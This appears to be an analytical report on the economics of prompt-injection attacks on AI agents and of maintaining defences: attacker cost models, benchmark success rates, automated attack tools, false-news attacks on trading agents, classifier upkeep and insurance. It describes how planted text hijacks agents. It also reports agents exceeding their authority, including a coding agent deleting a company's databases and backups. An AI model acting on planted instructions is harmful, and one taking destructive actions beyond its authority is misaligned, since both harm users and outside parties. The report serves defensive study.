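Text planted on a public web page is a scalable attack. As Anthropic points out, one such text can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to target particular users. Suppose the text costs $150 to develop, works on 0.2% of the agents that read it, and earns $100 each time it works. The attacker then earns an average of 20 cents per agent and breaks even after 750 agents have read the text. If a better defence cuts the success rate to 0.02%, the attacker needs 7,500 agents to read it, which may not be hard to achieve on a popular page.

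An attacker who researches each victim can't make up for a low success rate by attacking more people, because each one adds to the cost. If the research costs $50 per victim and 5% of attempts succeed, each success has to bring in more than $1,000 for the attacker to profit, so most people aren't worth attacking.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that AI is weakening this protection. Skilled labour was scarce, so attackers used to choose between concentrating on a few valuable targets and hitting thousands with the same generic tool. An AI agent can study each victim's files and tailor the attack for very little money, so the attacks can be profitable even if most of them fail. In the example above, cutting the research cost from $50 to 50 cents lowers the required gain from $1,000 to $10.

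This position paper is about AI agents that break into software, and it doesn't measure anyone's profits. Still, the argument about tailoring seems to apply at least as well to prompt injection, where the attack is text, which language models write cheaply. It applies less well to the work that follows a successful hijack, such as turning stolen files into money.

### Do repeated attempts add up?

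Attempts on one target would add up in the same way as false alarms in a session if each had the same independent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would then be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Even an attack that rarely succeeds would almost certainly work eventually if the attacker could keep trying. Published tests can be used to check this. In November 2025, Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

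The table compares these results with those expected under independence. It also includes Anthropic's July 2026 results on Gray Swan's newer benchmark and a February 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, which VentureBeat reported.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
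| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The tests differ, so comparing the rows doesn't cleanly measure progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. Within each row, though, attackers who kept trying succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent.

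This is probably because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose these attacks never worked on 37% of the cases in the Opus 4.5 test, and each attempt on the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, which are almost exactly the measured rates. A single success rate for every case does not fit the measurements, though other mixtures might.

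Under this mixture, a target that has withstood 30 attempts is probably one of the resistant ones, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped from 4.7% to about 1%. When vulnerability is uneven in this way, an attacker therefore does better to spread attempts across many targets than to keep attacking one.

Successful attacks were also clustered in Anthropic's coding tests without detectors. Against Opus 5, about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, those successes would have been spread across about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only 13. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. With equal odds for every attempt, that would have been enough to breach all 40 scenarios, but the attacks breached only 23. When Opus 5 operated a graphical interface, all the successful attacks were in a single scenario out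 of 14.

The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to an individual company's risk. A deployment that resembles one of the scenarios that were easy to attack may be much less safe than the average, while a deployment closer to the other scenarios may be safer against persistent attackers than the formula predicts.

Attacks on different victims aren't independent either. If a thousand people run the same model in the same product, a text that works on one may work on most of them. The average number of hijacks is still *N* × *p*, but the results vary more, because many texts fail everywhere and a few succeed widely. An attacker who can try texts on a copy of the product can discard the failures before publishing anything. The published texts could then have a much higher success rate than a test that counts every attempt would show.

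Gray Swan's newer benchmark accounts for some of this selection, because the 1,130 attacks in its 28 scenarios had already worked on several models. Opus 5's score of 2.0% is therefore more impressive than the same score against random attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

### What attacks have cost in tests

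*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training PIMiner, an automated attacker built to test defences, at about $20. That covers only queries to the models PIMiner attacks during training, and assumes the user already has a subscription to Claude Code, which runs the attacking side. At normal prices, the attacking models would add about $127, for a total of about $147.

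The researchers compare the $20 with the cost of rival methods, which need around 10,000 queries to the target, or over $100 for a model such as GPT-5. The comparison leaves out most of PIMiner's own cost, so it doesn't show that PIMiner is cheaper overall. The rival methods' figures work out to roughly one cent per query.

The same investment produced very different results against different models. PIMiner succeeded within ten attempts in 16 of 21 test cases against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 21 against Claude Opus 4.5. All the Claude, Gemini and GPT models in the study are well behind current ones.

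Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, counted queries instead of money. They trained an attacking model against a small version of Meta's SecAlign and compared it with methods that start afresh on every case. Across 1,700 test cases, the counts were:

| Method | Training queries | Queries per test case | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 |
| Cheapest method without training | 0 | 43.8 | 74,460 |
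| Most expensive method without training | 0 | 114.2 | 194,140 |

Training PISmith takes 15,000 queries, regardless of the number of targets. PISmith then uses about 34 fewer queries per case than the alternative that needs the fewest, so it takes about 440 cases to recover the training queries. An attacker interested in one company would use fewer queries without training, whereas one with thousands of targets would save many queries. These counts leave out the computing needed to train the attacking model.

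These figures suggest that *F* can be a few hundred dollars, close to the $150 in the web page example, whereas it might once have been weeks of an expert's time. The full cost of a crime would be higher. The researchers could practise on copies of their targets and learned whether each attempt had worked. A criminal may have neither advantage, and also has to place the text, collect the proceeds and avoid arrest.

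### One false headline and many trading agents

Robinhood, a US broker, began letting customers connect AI agents to their trading accounts in 2026. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studied what a false news item could do to such agents. The attacker in the study has no access to the agent and can only post where the agent gets its news. The main test agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, and decided whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks.

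False news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Two short false reports changed it every time, on all 15 stocks. More capable models did better but remained vulnerable. Five of the strongest attacks changed GPT-5's decisions in 45% of cases. A different set of attacks changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions in 46% of cases when the false item looked like any other headline.

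A false item costs less than a cent to generate and almost nothing to post. In a simulation on historical prices, one such item led an agent with a $20,000 balance to place orders worth about $16,000. The attacker pays nothing extra for each additional agent that reads the same feed, so *c* is zero and *N* could be large. With 1,000 such agents, one post might set off $16 million of trades.

Wang and Saxena extrapolated the figure for many agents by multiplying the effect they measured on one agent at a time. This assumes that the agents use similar models and instructions, read the item at about the same time and act without a human check. An item about one company changed only 7% of decisions about trades in another, so the attacker would need a new item for each stock, though not for each victim.

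Moving other people's money is also much less valuable to an attacker than stealing it. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that someone who traded ahead of the agents could make around $10 per agent, assuming a thinly traded stock. The attacker would need capital, a brokerage account and good timing, and would leave a record of the trades. In the simulation, a single false item left the victims slightly better off on average, because ordinary price movements mattered more than one forced trade.

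The attacker's gain *G* can therefore be tiny compared with the disruption. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The US stock market lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, but that sum didn't go to the hackers. An unprofitable attack can still do serious damage if someone carries it out for political reasons.

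### Which term does a defence change?

A defender can influence four terms in the profit formula. The table shows the effect on a scalable attacker, whose cost per reader starts near zero.

| Term | Controls that change it | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | Training, classifiers, isolating the agent from untrusted text | Needs more readers to break even |
| Gain per success, *G* | Fewer permissions, approval for payments | Needs more readers to break even |
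| Number of readers, *N* | Removing planted pages, sharing warnings | May never recover the fixed cost |
| Cost per attempt, *c* | Blocking senders, requiring verified accounts | Loses money on every reader once *c* exceeds *p* × *G* |

Defences that reduce *p* are the most common. A tenfold reduction makes each reader worth a tenth as much to the attacker, who can compensate by reaching ten times as many readers as long as *c* is zero. Raising *c* above the value of a reader would make the attack unprofitable at any scale. In the web page example, each reader is worth 20 cents, so an extra cost of 21 cents per reader would be enough.

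The trouble is that few defences can impose such a cost on text that agents find for themselves. Email gives defenders more to work with, because a mail service can block a sender it catches. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, and the service catches and permanently blocks the attacker after 10% of failures. If attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

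0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.1) ≈ 2%

If the service catches only 1% of failures, the chance is 17%. A classifier that misses many attacks can still be useful if one detection ends the campaign. But attackers can open new accounts, and then each detection costs them only the price of a new account.

Lowering *G* works even against attacks that no defence detects. Wang and Saxena propose limiting how much of a portfolio an agent may move on one unverified report. A 10% limit would cut the forced trades in their example from $16,000 to $2,000, though they didn't test this. They did test lowering *p* by having three analyst models examine the same material and another model combine their views before the agent trades. Attack success fell from 75% to 9%. Having the analysts debate one another reduced it only to 74%. The extra model calls also take time, which matters because news quickly loses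 its value to a trader.

None of these terms stays fixed once attackers respond. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker who invests both in stronger attacks and in wearing down the particular defence in use. If the chance of a breach is 50% when neither side invests, the formula simplifies to

chance of a breach = *h* ÷ (*h* + 1 + *e* × *d*)

where *h* is the strength of the attack, *d* the amount of defence, and *e* how much each unit of defence helps. With *h* = 1 and *e* × *d* = 9, the chance is 9%. If the attacker doubles *h*, it rises to 17%. If the same investment also halves *e*, it rises to 27%. These numbers are invented, and Bono doesn't estimate the real ones, but the model gives a reason why a popular defence may decline. The more defenders rely on it, the more an attacker gains by breaking it.

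Defenders can attack their own systems with tools like PIMiner to find weaknesses before attackers do. Bono expects this to reduce the attacker's advantage without removing it, because an attacker can use a new weakness immediately, while a company has to make sure the fix doesn't break anything.

Sharing information about attacks may help more. In Bono's model, an attacker benefits from having many routes into a system, but that advantage disappears if what defenders learn on one route fully carries over to detection on the others. The same reasoning applies to planted web text, because the attacker relies on reusing one text many times. If the first company to find the text warns the rest after 100 readers, the attack in the earlier example earns $20 on average, less than the $150 it cost. Bono also argues, informally and not from the model, that companies may share too little because each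 bears the cost of reporting while others get most of the benefit.

### Why have large losses been few?

Google's study of planted text on public web pages found that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and criminals have also put hidden instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. The profit condition predicts this when planting text costs almost nothing and more agents browse the web. But the rise doesn't show whether anyone is making money, because a count of attempts gives neither *p* nor *G*.

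Few large losses have been publicly documented so far. Many of the known hijacks of real products, such as the one that made Claude Cowork upload a user's files, were demonstrations by researchers.

One explanation is that the attacks don't pay well yet. Many agents can't move money without approval or have little worth stealing, so *G* is low for a typical reader. An attacker who plants text on a public page also can't choose who reads it, and most readers may use a well-defended model or software that ignores the text. Someone who already makes money from phishing has little reason to switch to attacking agents.

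The attacker also has to turn stolen access into money. A password or a customer list can be sold, but many things an agent can be tricked into doing, such as sending a strange reply or deleting a calendar entry, are worth nothing to a thief. In the trading study, an extreme case, $16,000 of forced trades yielded an estimated $10 of profit.

Losses may also go unnoticed, because a hijacked agent's tool calls can look like normal work. A company that finds its data for sale may be unable to trace the leak to an email that an assistant summarised months earlier. If it does trace the leak, it may prefer not to publicise it.

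The lack of public reports is weak evidence about how often attacks succeed. Suppose agents read a million malicious texts in a year and 0.2% of them work, resulting in 2,000 hijacks. If one hijack in 100 reaches something valuable, there are 20 serious losses, and if companies recognise and disclose one in ten of those, the public hears of two. These figures are invented, but plausible changes to any of them could turn two public cases into none or into dozens.

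How much a company should spend on defence depends partly on which explanation is right. If attacks are rare because agents have little worth stealing, losses should grow as companies give agents more authority, even if the models become no easier to hijack. If the losses are hidden, companies are already underestimating them.

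## What does upkeep cost, and who pays?

A defence that makes attacks unprofitable today may not do so next year, because attackers adapt and the agent keeps changing. Keeping the defence effective takes labour and computing, and those who could do that work often aren't the ones who lose money when it isn't done.

### Why defences decay

Suppose a company sets up the email assistant so that it can read mail and draft replies but has no tool for sending anything. Several kinds of change can weaken that protection over the next year:

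- **New models:** The provider replaces the model, and the new one responds differently to the instructions and markings that helped the old one ignore planted text.
- **New tools:** A team connects the assistant to the company's chat service so that it can post daily summaries. The assistant now has a way to send data out, although nobody touched its mail settings.
- **Changed permissions:** Someone grants broader access for an urgent job and forgets to remove it.
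- **New attacks:** Attackers find wording that the company's filter doesn't recognise.
- **Changed business rules:** The company lowers the largest refund that staff may approve from $500 to $300, but the policy that checks the agent's tool calls still allows $500.

Apart from new attacks, these changes come from people doing their ordinary jobs, who may not know that a security control depended on the old arrangement. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Omar Khawaja of the data company Databricks warns that existing controls assume static assets, while AI components change constantly. Similarly, BSA, a software trade association, told NIST that agents switch between tools, which makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

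Many companies would struggle to notice such changes. Help Net Security cites a survey in which only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access.

### Fitting a defence to an agent

How much work a change causes depends partly on how deeply the defence reaches into the agent. Wang and colleagues sorted the 41 defences in their review by what a developer must alter to install them:

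| What the developer must change | Defences |
|---|---|
| Large parts of the agent's structure, as in the dual-model pattern | 7 |
| The structure of the prompt | 8 |
| The model itself | 4 |
| Nothing inside the agent, because the defence attaches from outside | 22 |

A defence attached from outside is the easiest to keep when the model changes, though it may need adjusting if the new model uses tools differently, while a defence built into the model is lost when the model is replaced. The study's counts describe how hard the defences are to install. The study did not measure how many hours of maintenance each one needs.

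Ten of the 41 also rely on people to write policies or authorise data transfers. Wang and colleagues leave open how willing users are to do this and whether they can write good policies.

### What each control needs

Model developers can spread the cost of retraining over all their customers. A company that trains its own resistant model has to repeat the work whenever it adopts a new model, and the method may not transfer. For example, an attempt to fit ASIDE to an OpenAI model failed. Probes also need retraining for each new model, because their weights are fitted to one model's activations.

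Classifiers need fresh examples of attacks and harmless work, and sometimes new kinds of information. Anthropic now gives auto mode's classifier the status of a project's files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes. It has also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks.

People have to spend time maintaining policies. Suppose a company has 20 agents with 15 tools each, and a separate policy for each agent's use of each tool. If someone spends ten minutes every quarter checking that each policy is still right, reviewing all 300 takes 200 hours a year, not counting time spent fixing mistakes. These numbers are invented, but they show why a policy language that allows very precise rules can take a lot of staff time to use.

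Sandbox settings tend to loosen over time. People add a destination to the approved list when an agent's work stops without it, but nothing prompts them to remove one that is no longer needed. The expired domain on Salesforce's list was a leftover of this kind.

The same thing happens to the rules that let commands run without a prompt. To limit the damage, auto mode ignores the broadest of them, such as a rule that allows any Python program, until the user switches to another mode. Garner Health, a company with 550 employees, made auto mode its default and, according to Anthropic, no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of approved commands. Much of the upkeep has moved to Anthropic, which can do it once for everyone but knows less about Garner Health's business.

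Companies also have to repeat their tests. Nancy Wang of the password-manager company 1Password told Help Net Security that every model update, prompt change or reconfiguration should automatically trigger a set of attacks, with experts investigating only the meaningful differences. Wang would test agents with access to sensitive data continuously and the rest periodically. A Stanford laboratory found that choosing attacks automatically cut the computing cost of testing by 42% to 58% compared with simpler approaches.

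Cheap testing matters because detecting a small decline in security takes many attempts. If an update doubles the attack success rate from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. Attempts on the same scenario aren't independent, so the real number is higher. A company that runs 100 attacks after each update will detect a severe decline but not a gradual one.

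### Security rules that nothing enforces

Some security rules lose their effect unnoticed because no software enforces them. Developers who use Claude Code often write standing instructions in a text file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads when it works on a project. The model may not follow a rule in that file, so a developer who wants to block an action outright has to set up a separate control, such as a permission rule.

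*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how many of their security rules had a matching control. Software extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model marked 870 of them as security rules and looked for a built-in control that could enforce each one without extra code. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 extracts.

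Only 4.4% had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%) by the strictest standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule. The share was 14.3% under one practitioner's looser reading and 16.6% under the language model's labels.

Three rules from the study show why matches are rare:

- "Do not run rails credentials" has a match, because a permission rule can block that exact command.
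- "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because permission rules check commands and file locations, not the contents of files.
- A rule to run a publishing command only when making a release also has none. A permission rule can block the command or ask every time, but it can't tell whether a release is under way.

Teams' own scripts or checks outside Claude Code, which the study didn't examine, may still enforce some of the 95% of rules that lack a built-in control. The method also found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files, and many of the files came from small, recent projects. Still, most rules lacked a built-in control under all three standards, and a second collection of files gave similar results.

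Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because developers who write a rule there get no feedback about whether anything will enforce it. A test may fail when a programmer breaks ordinary code, but no warning appears when a new model starts to ignore an instruction or a colleague deletes it while tidying the file. Yan cites earlier research in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

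Even a list of one product's controls is hard to get right. Yan made a reference table of Claude Code's controls for the study, and a later check found one entry backwards, one imprecise and one control missing. None of the errors changed a result, but a company that wrote its policies from a similar table might get those policies wrong.

### One round of testing and repair

Anthropic has described one round of upkeep on auto mode in some detail. It worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company:

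1. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past the classifier.
2. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting.
3. Apollo tested the new version on other attacks, which Anthropic never received.

Among these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, so the changes did more than block the examples Anthropic had studied. But the new version also missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

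Two per cent sounds negligible, but it applies to a much larger group. Suppose the old version misses 120 of 1,000 attacks and catches 880. The update fixes 60 of the misses and creates about 18 new ones, so nearly a third of the gain disappears. In general, if an update fixes a share *g* of the misses and loses a share *r* of the catches, a miss rate of *m* becomes

*m* × (1 − *g*) + (1 − *m*) × *r*

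With *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.02, a miss rate of 12% falls to 7.8% after one round and 5.7% after two, but it never gets below about 3.8%, where each update breaks as much as it fixes. The values of *g* and *r* may differ in later rounds, but the calculation shows why a developer has to test against old attacks as well as new ones.

Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode, so the 7% isn't an estimate of what auto mode misses in ordinary use. Anthropic also didn't report whether the repair caused more false alarms.

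### Can software write the new defences?

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, tried to automate this work. CAITLYN is a defence that attaches to an agent from outside and screens incoming text, first with fixed rules and then with a language model. When an attack gets through, a slower part of the system writes a new defence:

1. A language model receives the missed attack, along with similar attacks from the past, and writes a detection rule.
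2. Software tests the rule on known attacks and on harmless text, while another model reviews it.
3. If the rule catches too little or blocks too much, the first model tries again.
4. A rule that passes joins the library, with a record of where it came from.

The researchers tested 200 new attacks that hide false details in ordinary material, such as a wrong contact address in a supplier's record. Without new rules, the attacks succeeded about 78% of the time across three agents. Adding four machine-written rules cut their success rate to about 39%.

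The improvement looks smaller on unseen attacks. In the test above, the system had learned from its misses on the same collection of attacks it was tested on. In another experiment, the researchers held back 100 of the 200 attacks and let the system learn from the rest, one family of attacks at a time. Detection of the held-back attacks rose from 16% to 30%, without more false alarms. When the system received all the families at once, it produced no usable rules. The successful run used about 105,000 tokens, which costs very little, so computing cost isn't the main obstacle to this kind of upkeep.

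Liang and colleagues also let an attacker read the four rules and rewrite 113 blocked attacks, with up to five tries each. The attacker got 38 through. One more update blocked all 38, but the false positive rate on harmless text rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. For a company that screens 10,000 harmless texts a day, that means 200 false alarms a day instead of 40. The attacker didn't get another turn, so the experiment doesn't show how further rounds would go. If each round added as many false alarms as this one, the defence would probably become unusable while the attacker could still find new ways through.

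False alarms also varied widely between benchmarks, even without new rules. CAITLYN blocked none of the harmless cases on AgentDojo but 12.9% to 19.4% of those on ASPI, a benchmark in which the agent asks the user a clarifying question and the attack arrives in the reply. Simpler defences that relied on a language model's verdict blocked 3.2% to 9.7%. The researchers attribute the false alarms to harmless conversations that resemble attacks. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 31 harmless cases, of which CAITLYN would have blocked four to six, so the exact rates are very uncertain. The results still suggest that a company should measure false alarms on its own work before letting software add rules.

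Automated upkeep still needs people. An attacker could submit fake examples to make CAITLYN write bad rules, so human experts review any rule before CAITLYN's installations share it. By default, the system also writes new defences at most ten times a day, because an attacker could otherwise run up the bill by triggering it repeatedly.

### Who can prevent a loss, and who suffers it?

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a shared responsibility and says safeguards will need continuous reassessment. The table uses the Forum's division of roles and takes the email assistant as its example. The last column is a rough guess at what each party would lose if the assistant leaked a customer's records.

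| Party | What it can maintain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, and often classifiers | Some reputation |
| Tool or harness provider | Checks on tool calls, labels on returned data | Little, unless customers blame the tool |
| Company that deploys the assistant | Permissions, sandbox, logs | Investigation, lawsuits, lost business |
| Employee who uses it | The access they grant and the tasks they set | Time, perhaps trouble at work |
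| Customer | Nothing | Privacy, possibly money |

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argues that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. Schneier's *Economics of Information Security* (2005) gives the example of cash machines in Britain and the Netherlands, where poor regulation let banks pass the cost of fraud on to their customers. The banks therefore had too little reason to secure the machines, and the customers had no way to secure them.

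The condition for a worthwhile control from the start of the report needs one more term to cover such cases. If a party bears only a share *s* of the loss, the control pays for that party when

*s* × (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose the maker of a mail tool could spend $20,000 a year labelling which parts of each message came from a stranger, and this would prevent $200,000 a year in losses among its 1,000 customers. The labels are worth having, but if the toolmaker bears only 5% of the losses, it would spend $20,000 to save $10,000, so it would leave the labels out. The customers could pay more for a safer tool, but each would save only about $200 a year and would find it hard to check whether the labels were any good.

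Auto mode's classifier in Claude Code uses some extra tokens for every call it checks, and users had been paying for them. In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it stopped charging for these tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It said it planned to do the same for business customers and for those who reach its models through cloud providers. Users on the four plans no longer save money by turning the classifier off. Anthropic now pays for the computing, which gives it a reason to make the classifier cheaper but also a reason to check fewer actions.

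The change covers only the computing costs. Users still lose time to false alarms, and the data's owner still suffers if the classifier misses something. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The newest surviving copy was three months old. There was no attacker, and the agent had used a valid access token with too many permissions. A token with fewer permissions might have prevented the loss, but PocketOS had to deal with the consequences regardless of who was at fault.

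Some victims have no connection to the agent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the agent's actions reached an outside party. The agents were in training or under test, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary products, but the outsiders had no say in how the laboratories configured their tests.

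### Help from standards

Companies have asked the government to take on some of this work. Riggs and colleagues found in a NIST report that security concerns are a barrier to adoption, and that respondents wanted guidance on implementing controls, support for sharing information, and standards. Most of this help would spread a fixed cost across companies. If NIST works out how to restrict an agent's credentials, thousands of companies don't have to do it separately.

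In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 of the responses for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. The most common request was to extend NIST's existing security frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one, which would limit upkeep for companies that already follow the existing ones. Respondents also asked for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, which would help defenders learn from one another's incidents.

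Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that complying with a standard burdens small firms more than large ones, and that a standard based on one company's design gives that company an advantage. They also doubt that a voluntary standard stays voluntary, because courts may treat it as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers may require it. If that happens, a company that neglects upkeep could have to pay for losses that now fall on its customers.

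In October 2026, NIST issued ten principles for agents' identities and permissions, including that access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST says current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten.

The same month, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The practices focus on harmful actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it, so a hijacked email assistant falls outside the main focus.

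### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance has roughly the opposite gap. Most policies are written for security events such as unauthorised access, which a hijacking may well involve. An insurance executive told Reuters for *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no misuse of credentials. One example is an agent that exceeds its task and deletes a database using its own valid token.

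Other policies are getting narrower. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, published optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have filed to adopt them. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion, for any claim that arises from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI.

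Some cyber insurers now explicitly cover AI incidents, but often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude a single AI failure that hits many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake. Many companies rely on the same few models, so this exclusion could apply when a neglected defence does the most damage.

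The insurer Cowbell plans to sell a separate AI liability policy to small and medium-sized US businesses starting January 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy will cover agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, including the cost of misdirected payments.

Insurers could reward upkeep by charging less to companies that test their agents and remove old permissions. But they have few past claims to learn from, and Reuters reports that they find these risks hard to price. Until they have better data, a company that maintains its controls well may pay about the same premium as one that doesn't.

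## How do the constraints decide which controls are chosen?

Slow checks, lost tasks, false alarms and upkeep all cost something, and a company can compare controls by expressing each cost in money. For an agent that does similar work every month,

monthly cost = running cost + false alarms + value of lost tasks + (attacks × success rate × loss per success)

Running cost covers upkeep as well as computing. The best control is the one with the lowest total cost, as long as the company doesn't count the same loss twice. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) measured false positive rates of about 10% for many defences and concluded that false alarms were the main reason agents using them completed fewer tasks. The total for false alarms should therefore include only those the agent recovers from, since those that end a task are already counted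 as lost tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a month, worth $2 each, and attackers target 10 of them. These numbers are invented, as are the rest in this example. With no defence, 5% of the attacks succeed. A filter lets 1% succeed and costs $200 a month in overhead and false alarms. Isolating the agent from untrusted text stops every attack but loses 15% of the tasks, worth $3,000. If *L* is the loss from one successful attack, the monthly costs are

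- no defence: 10 × 0.05 × *L* = 0.5 × *L*
- filter: 200 + 10 × 0.01 × *L* = 200 + 0.1 × *L*
- isolation: 3,000

| Loss per successful attack | No defence | Filter | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $210 | $3,000 |
| $5,000 | $2,500 | $700 | $3,000 |
| $28,000 | $14,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,200 | $3,000 |

The filter is worth having if a successful attack costs more than $500, and it is cheaper than isolation until that cost reaches $28,000. Isolation would look even worse if the example included its running cost, which was high in the tests described earlier.

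Isolation is expensive here because the company loses work across all 10,000 tasks to protect the few where an attack would be serious. Suppose 1,000 of the tasks involve the company's bank account, and a successful attack costs $100,000 on one of these tasks and $1,000 on any other. If attackers choose tasks at random, one attack a month hits a bank task and nine hit other tasks.

| Choice | Overhead and false alarms | Lost tasks | Expected loss from attacks | Total |
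|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter everything | $200 | $0 | $1,090 | $1,290 |
| Isolate everything | $0 | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Isolate bank tasks, filter the rest | $180 | $300 | $90 | $570 |

Isolating only the bank tasks costs less than half as much as the next best choice. But this assumes that isolation breaks 15% of the bank tasks, the same share as for the other tasks. If it broke more than 51%, filtering everything would be cheaper. It could well break that many, since CaMeL completed only 13.3% of harmless tasks in the Amazon team's test.

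Only the isolated agent should have the payment tool. If the agent that handles ordinary tasks can also reach the bank account, an attacker can hijack it during one of those tasks and make a payment.

### Where the comparison fails

The number of attacks is the hardest input to estimate, because a company may never notice the ones that succeed. With one attack a month instead of ten, the filter in the first example is a better choice than isolation if a successful attack costs less than $280,000. With 100 attacks a month, that threshold falls to $2,800. A company that can't tell which attack rate is closer to its own can't use this comparison to choose between the two controls, unless its possible losses per successful attack are well outside that range.

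Attackers also adapt to the defence. If they learn to get past the filter and 5% of attacks succeed again, the company is paying $200 a month for nothing, and isolation becomes the cheaper choice, at $5,600 instead of $28,000.

The control with the lower average cost can still expose a company to a loss it wouldn't survive. At $20,000 per successful attack, the filter costs an average of $2,200 a month and isolation costs $3,000. But over a year of 120 attacks, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is 1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%. If a single $20,000 loss would bankrupt the business, it should pay the extra $800 a month for isolation.

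The loss may also fall on someone else. A company that bears only a tenth of a $100,000 loss counts only $10,000 and chooses the filter, even though isolation would be cheaper overall. In payments, for example, Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that US law treats a transfer from a consumer's account as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Whether the consumer can recover the money from the agent's provider is less settled. Six banks that published principles for AI shopping in September 2026 called the allocation of liability unclear and inefficient, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

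### Three deployments

A company can often choose sensibly without exact figures, because one constraint rules out so many controls. That constraint is said to bind first.

| Deployment | What binds first | What it rules out | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding agent | The developer's attention | Approving every command | A sandbox, a classifier for actions that leave it, review before production |
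| Assistant that reads email and web pages | Loss of useful work | Isolation from untrusted text | Broad reading, restricted sending, filters as an extra |
| Unattended agent that moves money | The size of a possible loss | Relying on a classifier alone | Spending limits, fixed payees, approval of exceptions |

### A supervised coding agent

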